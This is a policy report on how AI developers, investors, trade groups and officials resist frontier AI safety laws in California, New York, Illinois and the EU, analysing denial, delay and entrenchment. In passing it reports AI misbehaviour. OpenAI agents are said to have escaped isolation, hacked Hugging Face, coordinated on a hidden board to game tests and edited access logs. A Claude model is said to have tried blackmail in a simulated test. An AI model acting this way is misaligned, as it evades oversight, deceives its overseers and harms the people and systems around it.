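# How AI developers and their allies resist safety requirements

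## What counts as resisting a safety requirement, and what forms does it take?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed safety laws for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These laws require developers to do things like publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state or let an outside auditor check their conduct. Legislators wrote them with rare and very large harms in mind. The Illinois law covers, among other things, events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

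Some AI companies oppose safety laws, as do some investors, trade associations and public officials. They testify against bills, ask governors for vetoes, spend money on elections and go to court. Some of their objections are sound, since a rule can rest on a bad definition or cost more than the harm it prevents. In this report, *resistance* therefore means conduct that aims to prevent, weaken, postpone or escape a safety requirement, whatever the motive and whether or not it is justified.

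### What a safety requirement is

A *safety requirement* is a legal duty on AI developers meant to prevent serious harm. The usual ones are testing, publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents, undergoing audits and bearing liability for damage.

That is much narrower than "AI legislation", a phrase that Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) criticise in *Mapping AI Policy* because the media apply it to laws on deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI alike. They report that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology companies, counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The totals presumably depend on what is counted as an AI bill. For instance, more than half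 the states have a law on deceptive AI-made campaign material, but such laws don't require developers to do anything to prevent a catastrophe.

Curl and Rozenshtein also distinguish rules that prevent harm from rules that respond to it. Liability belongs among safety requirements where legislators use it to make developers careful before harm occurs, even though courts award damages afterward.

The most important word in the definition is "binding." In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News reported that the accord asks the companies to set up internal monitoring teams, use independent external auditors and have a board committee read the results. This is a *voluntary commitment*, a safety promise by a company that no law enforces. Illinois will require independent audits by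 law. The two audits might look identical on paper, but a company would break the law only by skipping the Illinois one.

A state can regulate AI audits in detail without requiring them. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that no developer has to hire one of these auditors, although an audit may reduce a company's liability.

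### From draft to enforcement

Suppose a state legislator wants every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety plan and send the findings to the state attorney general. This rule is hypothetical, though Illinois has a similar one. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. As National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, New York's statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

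While a rule is still a draft, the easiest way to stop it is to persuade the legislator to drop it. If that fails, an opponent can try to change the definitions, because moving a threshold slightly changes which companies the rule covers. Supporters of regulation also act at this stage. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze on state AI laws that was still only a discussion draft in Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

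Next, the government may ask the public for views. A written response is called a *consultation submission*. Objections at this stage can improve a rule, since a company that has run safety tests knows which ones are feasible. But if officials accept enough exceptions, the rule may end up requiring very little.

Opponents can also try to block or amend a bill in the legislature, then ask the governor to veto it. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but the governor signed it, Broadband Breakfast reported. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and the Senate never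 passed it. It is hard to know how much the letter affected the outcome. Broadband Breakfast credits the White House with helping to stop the bill, while Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

Signing a bill into law does not settle everything it requires. The invented rule requires an "independent" auditor, and someone has to define "independent". California's AB 1405 forbids auditors to review their own earlier work or to hold an interest that would impair their objectivity. Without those two prohibitions, a developer could hire the firm that wrote its safety plan to certify it. Officials settle many such questions after the vote, in rules and guidance. For example, New York's statute calls for recurring summaries of certain risk assessments,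 and the Department of Financial Services has made them quarterly.

The last stage is enforcement, where a duty can remain law but have no effect. Colorado's AI law went through several of these late stages, although it concerns discrimination in decisions about individuals, not frontier safety. The state passed the law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, a few weeks before it would have taken effect. The replacement has no general duty of care against discrimination and requires no annual impact assessment. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the attorney general was still taking comments on the detailed rules in October, and that a federal court had temporarily barred him from starting enforcement at the joint request of the parties. Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, but it is not yet clear when they will face penalties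 if they don't.

The size of the penalty matters too. Under New York's law, a first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as "large".

### The people involved, and what they are doing

The companies rarely act alone. *Allied actors* are the investors, trade associations, political groups, think tanks and officials who side with developers on a rule. CCIA acts as an ally when it asks for a veto, as the White House office did in Utah when it took the developers' side. The political groups include *super PACs*, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates.

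Whether an organisation is resisting a safety requirement depends on its position on that particular rule and cannot be inferred from its general politics. Fiefia is a Republican, but a Republican White House opposed his bill. The American Enterprise Institute is a conservative think tank, yet its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast.

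*Lobbying* is trying to influence officials over a law or policy, usually by professionals. It is legal, and advocates of stricter rules do it too. A *lobbying disclosure* is a legally required report of who paid whom to lobby, and on what subjects.

*Regulatory capture* is a state in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. People often infer it from lobbying, but proving it requires evidence that the industry brought about a specific official decision and that the public lost by it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president had not passed anything similar "because many are captive to special interests". He may be right, but this was a Democratic governor's accusation about Washington at a bill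 signing, and it does not supply that evidence.

*Preemption* means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. Developers have an understandable reason to want it. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require age verification but restrict the personal data a company would need to verify anyone. Schruers wants one national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered on the same panel that Congress could set a national standard by matching the strongest state protections.

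The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party audits, so the invented audit rule would have been void. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

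### The laws that recur

Five measures come up again and again in disputes about frontier AI.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, and liability for severe harm | Never became law: Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
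| RAISE Act (New York) | A published safety framework, a transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 72 hours, registration with the state | Final version signed in March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Assessment of catastrophic risks, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection, yearly independent audits | Signed in July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
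| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, incident reporting and security for the most capable general-purpose models; separate duties for "high-risk" uses | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025, those for high-risk uses do not yet apply |

The three American statutes are similar but not identical, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes for companies that must comply with all of them. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. New York also has a 24-hour rule for such emergencies. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, and Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field from November 2026, dates the first audits to 2028. At the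 federal level, Tam finds voluntary safeguards and several bipartisan bills for mandatory ones, none of which Congress has passed.

### Denial, delay and entrenchment

Back to the invented audit rule, which has now reached a committee hearing.

One form of resistance is *denial*, which means disputing that the risk exists or that it is serious enough to need a rule. For example, one developer's policy director testifies that no AI model has ever caused a catastrophe, that the people who predict one are guessing, and that an auditor would charge a large fee to find nothing.

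A second company's witness disagrees with him. She thinks future models could be very dangerous, and her chief executive has said so in public. But she argues that there is no accepted method for auditing a safety plan, and that a bad audit would give false comfort. She asks the committee to wait five years, and offers to commission a review and publish a summary in the meantime. This form of resistance is *delay*, which accepts the risk but argues for a later, weaker or voluntary response.

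A third company sends nobody. Its trade association has already persuaded the committee's staff to specify in the bill that only auditors accredited by a certain board may conduct the audits. Developers fund the board, which accredits two firms that both earn most of their income from developers. The bill passes, every company complies, and the attorney general receives a clean report each year. *Entrenchment* covers legal, institutional or economic arrangements like this one that make safety requirements hard to adopt, apply or enforce.

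The witness who asks for five years is resisting the rule, because her request would postpone it, but she could also be giving good advice. People who favour auditing evidently agree that the profession needs time to form. Illinois legislators plainly want audits, yet they gave companies until 2028. California's statute requires auditors to register starting in 2029, although Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

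Resistance does not always take a single form. CCIA's argument about conflicting state laws can support a request to veto a bill now and wait for Congress, which is delay, or a federal clause that forbids states to act at all, which is entrenchment. Because these acts have very different effects, it makes more sense to classify each act than the organisation behind it.

### Where the three forms come from

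Researchers studying climate politics were the first to classify this kind of resistance. *Climate Obstruction* (Ekberg, Forchtner, Hultman and Jylhä, 2022) sorts the ways people hold up climate action into primary, secondary and tertiary obstruction. Jylhä, Forchtner and Hultman returned to the scheme in *Still heating* (2024).

Primary obstruction is denying the evidence for human-caused climate change and spreading disinformation about it. The main example in *Still heating* is the "denial machine" that formed in the United States in 1989. Extractive companies paid for most of the work, and think tanks and lobbying bodies such as the Global Climate Coalition cast doubt on the science. Secondary obstruction opposes climate policy without disputing the science, for example by warning of deindustrialisation. *Still heating* judges this to have been the dominant strategy of recent decades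 and finds it across the political spectrum, from Social Democrats to the far right.

Denial and delay, as defined above, closely follow these two. Entrenchment does not follow tertiary obstruction, so it would be wrong to cite the climate researchers for it. They used "tertiary obstruction" to describe ways of living. Some people accept the science and worry about it, but go on eating meat because their family always has, or driving because their region built highways. Others avoid the subject because it is distressing. The researchers call this "living in denial" and stress that it need not be intentional. The equivalent for AI would be people in schools, hospitals and offices who think AI may be dangerous but still arrange their days around it, whereas a trade association that writes a convenient accreditation clause does so deliberately.

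Both ideas concern arrangements rather than arguments, which is why the third slot in the scheme was borrowed. A highway network obstructs climate policy without anyone making a claim about the climate, just as an accreditation board can obstruct an audit rule without anyone making a claim about AI. But the borrowed version concerns companies instead of ordinary people, and design, or at least possible design, instead of habit. Economic entrenchment may be unplanned, since a state that comes to depend on one company's tax payments will hesitate to fine it whether or not anyone intended that.

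Other climate scholars would exclude the original third type. *Climate Obstruction* (Roberts, Milani and colleagues, 2025), a global assessment with more than a hundred contributors, defines obstruction as intentional. *Climate Obstruction across Europe* (Brulle, Roberts and Spencer, 2024) concentrates on organised efforts led by corporations and their trade associations. Corporate entrenchment fits that work better. Brulle and colleagues observe, for instance, that industries that have lobbied a national government often get a second chance to slow the same policy in Brussels.

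Denial and delay are harder to separate than their names imply. Skillington, in the same 2024 volume as *Still heating*, uses the sociologist Stanley Cohen's distinction between three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people claim that something is untrue. In interpretive denial, they admit the facts but give them another meaning. In implicatory denial, they admit the facts and their meaning but resist what would follow from them. For AI, interpretive denial is the hard one to classify. A developer might grant that its model tried to break out of a test environment but say the behaviour means little because the test was artificial. This is denial if the developer concludes that no rule is necessary, but delay if it concludes that better tests should come before a rule.

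### A catalogue built from disputes over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives a different list, based on cases in which people made an explicit demand of those who build, use or govern an AI system. The researchers searched a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and the news, found 87 candidates and kept 43. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mainly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and discussed those until they agreed.

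They found that organisations under challenge responded in six ways: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who could challenge them and where, praising the system, keeping information secret, or conceding something and putting off the rest.

Resistance can involve playing down the harm (denial) or conceding the point but postponing action (delay). Idaho's health department, for example, settled a case in 2017 over its formula for setting Medicaid budgets but still had not fully carried out the settlement by 2026. Restriction and secrecy closely resemble entrenchment. In a dispute over a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, non-disclosure agreements required by the company kept elected representatives from telling residents about the project.

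The other two don't clearly fit any of the three forms. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination suit that employers made the hiring decisions and that it merely supplied a tool. The court rejected this. In a fight over a safety bill, the equivalent argument is that the law should bind whoever misuses a model and not its developer. People who argue this think the duty belongs to someone else, and sometimes they are right. They need not doubt the risk or want more time. Praise for the system is just as hard to place. Arkansas officials defended an algorithm that allotted home-care hours as "much more objective" than human assessors, which claims a benefit without addressing the harm. The three forms are therefore coarse, and longer lists exist, including one of 27 mechanisms by Abeba Birhane and colleagues.

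The 43 cases may also not be representative, since many of the organisations challenged were public bodies and most of the disputes concerned systems already in use, with identifiable victims. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources and stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything new from them. This is a sensible way to find out which responses occur, but it cannot show how common each one is or how often companies simply agree to what people ask.

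In 2023, an open letter known as the Pause Letter called on AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. It had famous signatories and enormous publicity, but the laboratories carried on training. Pi and colleagues group it with two other cases in which a visible coalition fell short, one over facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and the other over a Google contract with the Israeli government. They explain that the harms lay in the future, so people could dispute them, and that the demand threatened something the institutions cared about a great deal. Both explanations usually apply to rules for frontier models. Three cases are weak evidence for a general pattern, though, and since 2023 three American states have passed statutes about harms that have mostly not happened yet.

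### How far the climate comparison holds

Climate researchers can judge obstruction against a scientific consensus. Roberts and colleagues count only efforts to slow or block policies in line with the consensus on what it takes to avoid dangerous interference with the climate. Agreement on the underlying science is well documented. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues reviewed the abstracts of some 12,000 papers and found that 97 per cent of those taking a position endorsed human-caused warming. The science also produces targets. According to UN climate panel figures cited in *Still heating*, holding warming to around 1.5 degrees means cutting emissions by 43 per cent by 2030, so anyone can work out how far a given policy falls short.

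AI safety has nothing comparable. Tam writes that the likelihood and timing of the most serious risks remain uncertain, and experts dispute their size. No calculation shows that reporting incidents within 72 hours prevents more disasters than reporting them within 15 days. A fossil-fuel lobbyist who denied warming was contradicting a finding, whereas a developer who calls a safety bill excessive is usually contradicting a judgement, and other informed people may share the developer's view. This uncertainty does not in itself favour the opponents, since a risk of unknown size may turn out to be large, but it does mean that "denial", a term carried over from climate politics, should not imply dishonesty when applied to AI.

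The other big difference is that some AI developers announce the danger themselves. According to Jylhä and her co-authors, fossil-fuel companies acted against what their own science showed while their money funded a campaign of public doubt. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in November 2026, almost a third of its filing dealt with risks, including extraordinary ones from its own models, CBS News reported. Some of that is legal routine, since American securities law requires companies to list what could go wrong and a long list protects them in court. Even so, a company that has described these risks to investors would find it hard to deny them to a legislature. If it resists a rule, it will probably use delay or entrenchment, and the history of climate denial is the wrong part of the fossil-fuel comparison for understanding either.

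Certain arguments do carry over in similar form. In *Still heating*, a typical example of secondary obstruction is the plea to move cautiously because we cannot destroy our industry while others do nothing. Megan Stokes of CCIA told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting state laws would hurt startups and weaken American competitiveness. The similarity proves very little, because an argument can be sound even if an oil company has used one like it, so hers has to be checked on its own terms. The heaviest duties in New York begin at $500 million in revenue, so few startups will ever face them. But Stokes was also talking about state laws on chatbots, education and therapy, where a small company with no compliance department could well have to obey several conflicting rules.

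## How is the risk itself denied?

If advanced AI could not do serious harm, safety requirements would have nothing to prevent. People who dismiss the danger often mean different things. Some say the harm cannot happen. Others say that it is too unlikely or distant to regulate, that existing law already covers it, or that the people warning of it are not credible. Evidence for or against one of these claims may not affect the others. For example, proof that a chief executive exaggerated the danger for money would not help a legislature judge whether an AI model can break out of a test environment.

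In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of isolation and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*, around 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation set up a hidden message board to figure out how to pass impossible test tasks. They also tried to hack OpenAI's networks and to hide their behaviour by editing the access logs. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, called for slower development, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). Most of the statements below respond to these events.

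### "There is a 0% chance"

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. In September 2026 CBS asked him about predictions of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and he put the chance of the world ending that year at zero. In *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Hong (2026) reports Huang's argument that the warnings are not grounded in science and that safety is an engineering problem that companies should put their engineers to work on. Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate, and he did not say the chance of lesser disasters was zero.

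President Trump denied the risk without qualification. On September 14 he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speakerphone that robots and AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump has also called climate change and the Russia investigation hoaxes.

A probability of zero is very hard to defend. Huang would need to explain why no system built by 2030 could cause a catastrophe, but he only complains that the other side has not proved its case. If he is right about that, the probability is unknown rather than zero. Safety laws can also be justified by lesser dangers. The Illinois statute covers disasters far smaller than the end of the world, so a legislator could be certain that humanity will survive and still want companies to report incidents.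 HotHardware similarly criticizes Trump for rebutting a film plot about marching robots instead of the concerns Amodei and Altman had raised. They had said they worried that AI might take control of the internet away from people, or that one country or group might use it to gain power over everybody else.

### Too unlikely, or too far off

In May 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, discussed Anthropic's warnings on the *All-In* podcast. He said that mass unemployment and losing control of a superintelligence were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Both quotations are from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an admiring account of his campaign against the company. Sacks accepts that the risk is possible but disputes its size, which makes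 his claim much easier to defend than Trump's.

Computer scientists have made the same case for years. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such arguments, cites Andrew Ng's view that the future is too uncertain for worries about advanced AI to mean much. Michael Littman compared proposing specific safeguards now to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Another well-known comparison is to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

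The best reply is that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems they are for, so even a distant danger may call for early work. Laws take time too. Going by the Illinois timetable, a legislature that waits for unmistakable evidence will then wait another couple of years for an auditor. On the Mars comparison, the survey quotes the answer that we are already putting enormous resources into the trip, and that a better comparison would be sending everyone there without considering what they will breathe.

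Taken alone, the argument from lead time would justify preparing for any disaster someone can imagine, so it must be combined with some reason to think the danger is more than negligible. It also supports light precautions better than burdensome ones, so a duty to publish a safety plan is easier to justify this way than a ban on training.

Sacks himself later supplied a reason for disclosure. In a post on September 13, 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Legislators don't see it either. If the dispute is about evidence, and the companies hold most of the evidence, then "there's no evidence" is a weak objection to a law that would make them publish some. (Someone who wants more evidence before any law passes is usually arguing for delay, which is a different position.)

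### The law already covers it

The same post contains the fullest recent version of the claim that existing law is enough. Sacks told the two companies that they would face enormous product liability if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Customers also avoid models that behave unpredictably. He argued that after Hugging Face, it was simply good business to trade some power for reliability, and that no government approval process was needed. That month, Huang agreed that officials should hold companies accountable under existing laws before writing new ones. He added that the companies asking for regulation really want relief from existing law. He did not say which laws, but he may have meant antitrust law, since Sacks had accused the two chief executives of wanting it suspended so that they could slow down together.

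This is the most respectable of the four claims. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm, so officials don't have to know which safety test works best. It can also apply to small developers as well as large ones. Liability can itself be a safety requirement, so Sacks doesn't oppose all safety requirements.

A lawsuit works only when there is a victim, a traceable cause and a defendant with enough money. A trillion-dollar company can pay for a data breach but not for a pandemic, and once the damages exceed everything the company owns, a worse disaster costs its shareholders nothing more. Near misses don't lead to lawsuits, so if agents escape a test environment and nobody gets hurt, officials may never hear of it unless a law such as New York's requires a report.

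Governments can combine liability with regulation, as the EU does with product liability and the AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe already favours product liability, with strict rules that start on December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, a company pays for a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless.

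### The people warning us can't be trusted

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In an interview published on October 1, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that takes the dangers of AI very seriously, and he thinks its followers inside AI companies suffer from "paranoia". He called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and pointed out that Amodei's sister, the company's president, is married to a co-founder of one of the movement's main funders. Amodei says he is not an effective altruist.

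Huang said it makes no sense to him that people would build a technology while announcing that it will end the world, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He then said he didn't know what their motives were. According to Basu, Sacks has spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

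These accusations contradict each other. LeCun says Amodei sincerely believes what he says but is wrong, while Huang and Sacks say it is a ploy that serves some other purpose.

Attacks on credibility are fair when a claim depends on trust. If a company says its unreleased model is frightening and nobody outside can examine it, the company's interests matter a great deal. They matter much less once outsiders have an incident to study. Hinton and Bengio, who don't run Anthropic, are also deeply worried. Coxon gave up his job, and Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind with a similar warning. In an opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) objects that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon, but that doesn't make Coxon's warning wrong.

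Wilcox dismisses Anthropic's warnings as science fiction, then accuses the company of hypocrisy because its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs of an extreme simulated test. That result may well embarrass Anthropic, but it is also evidence for the kind of risk the company warns about.

### When scepticism is a scientific position

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy separate "denialism", which means dismissing the danger, from "skepticism", which means accepting some danger but doubting how large it is and asking for more research. The distinction is useful, but their survey then classifies sceptical arguments by type of mistaken thinking, which assumes that the sceptics are mistaken. Yampolskiy is also a party to the dispute, since he argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine.

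In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast without taking a side. They used several language models to break the interviews down into conclusions and the premises behind them, then labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired optimists with pessimists, 82 per cent of the pairs held incompatible conclusions. Yet the two sides differed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts.

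LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about questions such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun's argument is roughly that an AI system trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will work like a spam filter. He also argues that every past breakthrough has produced countermeasures, and that new techniques spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

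One can disagree with every step of that argument, but it is scientific because each step is a claim about the world that could turn out false. The study has limits. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and about three quarters of the conclusions rested partly on unstated premises that the language models filled in. It also analyses what people say, which may not be what they privately think.

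LeCun deserves some credit for addressing the Hugging Face incident directly. He told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI's test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". His criticism of the test environments is plausible, but his claim about the agents is hard to reconcile with their attempts to cover their tracks in the access logs. He also offers reassurance that he considers such incidents "totally preventable", but safety rules are usually meant to prevent accidents caused by poor design.

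Two signs can suggest that scepticism has turned into denial. One is that the speaker ignores contrary evidence, as Trump did when he dismissed the whole subject two months after the incident. The other is that the speaker contradicts the company's own risk documents, such as Anthropic's share filing. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that Nvidia is working to prevent further breaches by AI agents. This does not clearly contradict Huang's scepticism, because a person can fear breaches without expecting the apocalypse.

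A third sign is a concealed interest, but Huang's interest in selling AI chips is well known. He has also been open about how it connects with regulation. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that "doomer messages causes policy, and that policy may affect the industry", as quoted in Landymore's *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*. His interest is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that he disbelieves them. A sincere scientific opinion can still serve as denial if someone uses it to stop a bill, and the useful question for legislators is then whether the opinion is right.

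### Are safety warnings a ploy for regulatory capture?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that he also accused the company of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for Biden's AI agenda, lobbying that he thought endangered American startups. By August 2026 he was attacking a proposed federal body that would test and approve models before release. He attributed the idea to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that models would wait in line, China would win, and the agency would become "pure regulatory capture". In January, Huang had similarly suggested that companies seeking heavier regulation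 may not be acting in society's interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more careful version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to lie. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named for two groups that wanted bans on selling alcohol, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. Large developers can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business, and they can influence the definitions in the rules because they know far more about the technology than the officials who write them. R Street says it would be unfair to accuse the advocates of seeking regulatory capture, and that many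 of them are undoubtedly sincere.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, approaches the issue from the opposite political direction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, says that tobacco executives responded to the threat of regulation by asking for more research into present harm, whereas AI executives talk about future catastrophe. He argues that this talk makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the developers can control what they have made. He notes that executives who signed the Pause Letter did not pause. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

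Sacks and R Street think that fear of AI produces too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks it has saved the industry from regulation. They could both be partly right if they mean different rules. Frontier safety duties have advanced in three states and the EU, while Colorado has cut back its discrimination law and the EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply. Kayser-Bril would predict roughly this pattern, but the reason may be more ordinary: a discrimination law covers thousands of banks and employers, all of whom can complain, while a frontier law covers a handful of companies. Kayser-Bril has no document showing that executives planned the diversion, and he says they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

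The capture claim, that large developers want rules that crush small ones, fits poorly with New York's rules. Their $500 million revenue threshold covers Anthropic and exempts nearly every startup Sacks says he is defending.

The exemption only partly answers the argument. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year, a figure invented for illustration. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company just over the exemption threshold and 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion, so the rule could still favour the largest companies over a medium-sized challenger. Having to wait for federal approval would be a much bigger obstacle than having to publish a safety plan, particularly if the requirement covered smaller developers or models that anyone can download. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against the federal proposal than against any of the state laws.

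R Street and Sacks also describe the market differently. R Street says the big companies face intense competition and so might want the state's protection. Sacks says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly and that, by their own account, their lead is widening. If it is, they have less need of a law to hold back their rivals.

In July 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it, and asked them to remove provisions allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred. In August, after amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. In September 2025 the company endorsed SB 53, much of which requires developers to do what Anthropic was already doing, such as publishing a safety framework.

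If Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors with paperwork, as critics allege, it would not have asked for a weaker bill in 2024. Its endorsement of SB 53 fits the accusation better, since turning a company's existing practices into law requires little change from that company and binds everyone else. But a company that sincerely believed in those practices would do the same. Anthropic has also put $20 million into a political group that favours AI rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded one that opposes them. The accusation doesn't easily explain this split, because the rules would also protect OpenAI from small rivals.

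Anthropic has commercial interests in some policies. Pigman reports that Amodei has backed a ban on sending powerful Nvidia chips to China, which would hurt Chinese competitors as well as Nvidia. But Sacks has only described a motive and predicted what a future agency would do, and neither is evidence that regulatory capture has happened.

His attack on the evaluators is more concrete. He says METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Anyone can check this, and if it is true, the sensible response is a rule on auditor independence like the one in California's AB 1405. R Street prefers private governance, in which competing bodies lose business if they certify unsafe models, and it mentions credit-rating agencies as a working example. Those agencies gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008, and the banks that issued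 the securities paid for the ratings.

### What was left of denial by the end of 2026

The President of the United States backed outright denial of the risk in September, even after the Hugging Face incident. Few others went as far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated the incident as real and held OpenAI's management responsible for it. Vice President JD Vance said only that he found it a "bit weird" for AI companies to come "begging the government to regulate them". Sacks, whose alternative to regulation is to leave safety to developers, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

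The summer's events seem to have changed Huang's view of the risk very little. In January he had said that it was too simple to call everything the "doomers" say irrelevant, and that much of it was very sensible. In September, according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*, he still called safety concerns legitimate and still objected to predictions of doom, which he said "are hurtful".

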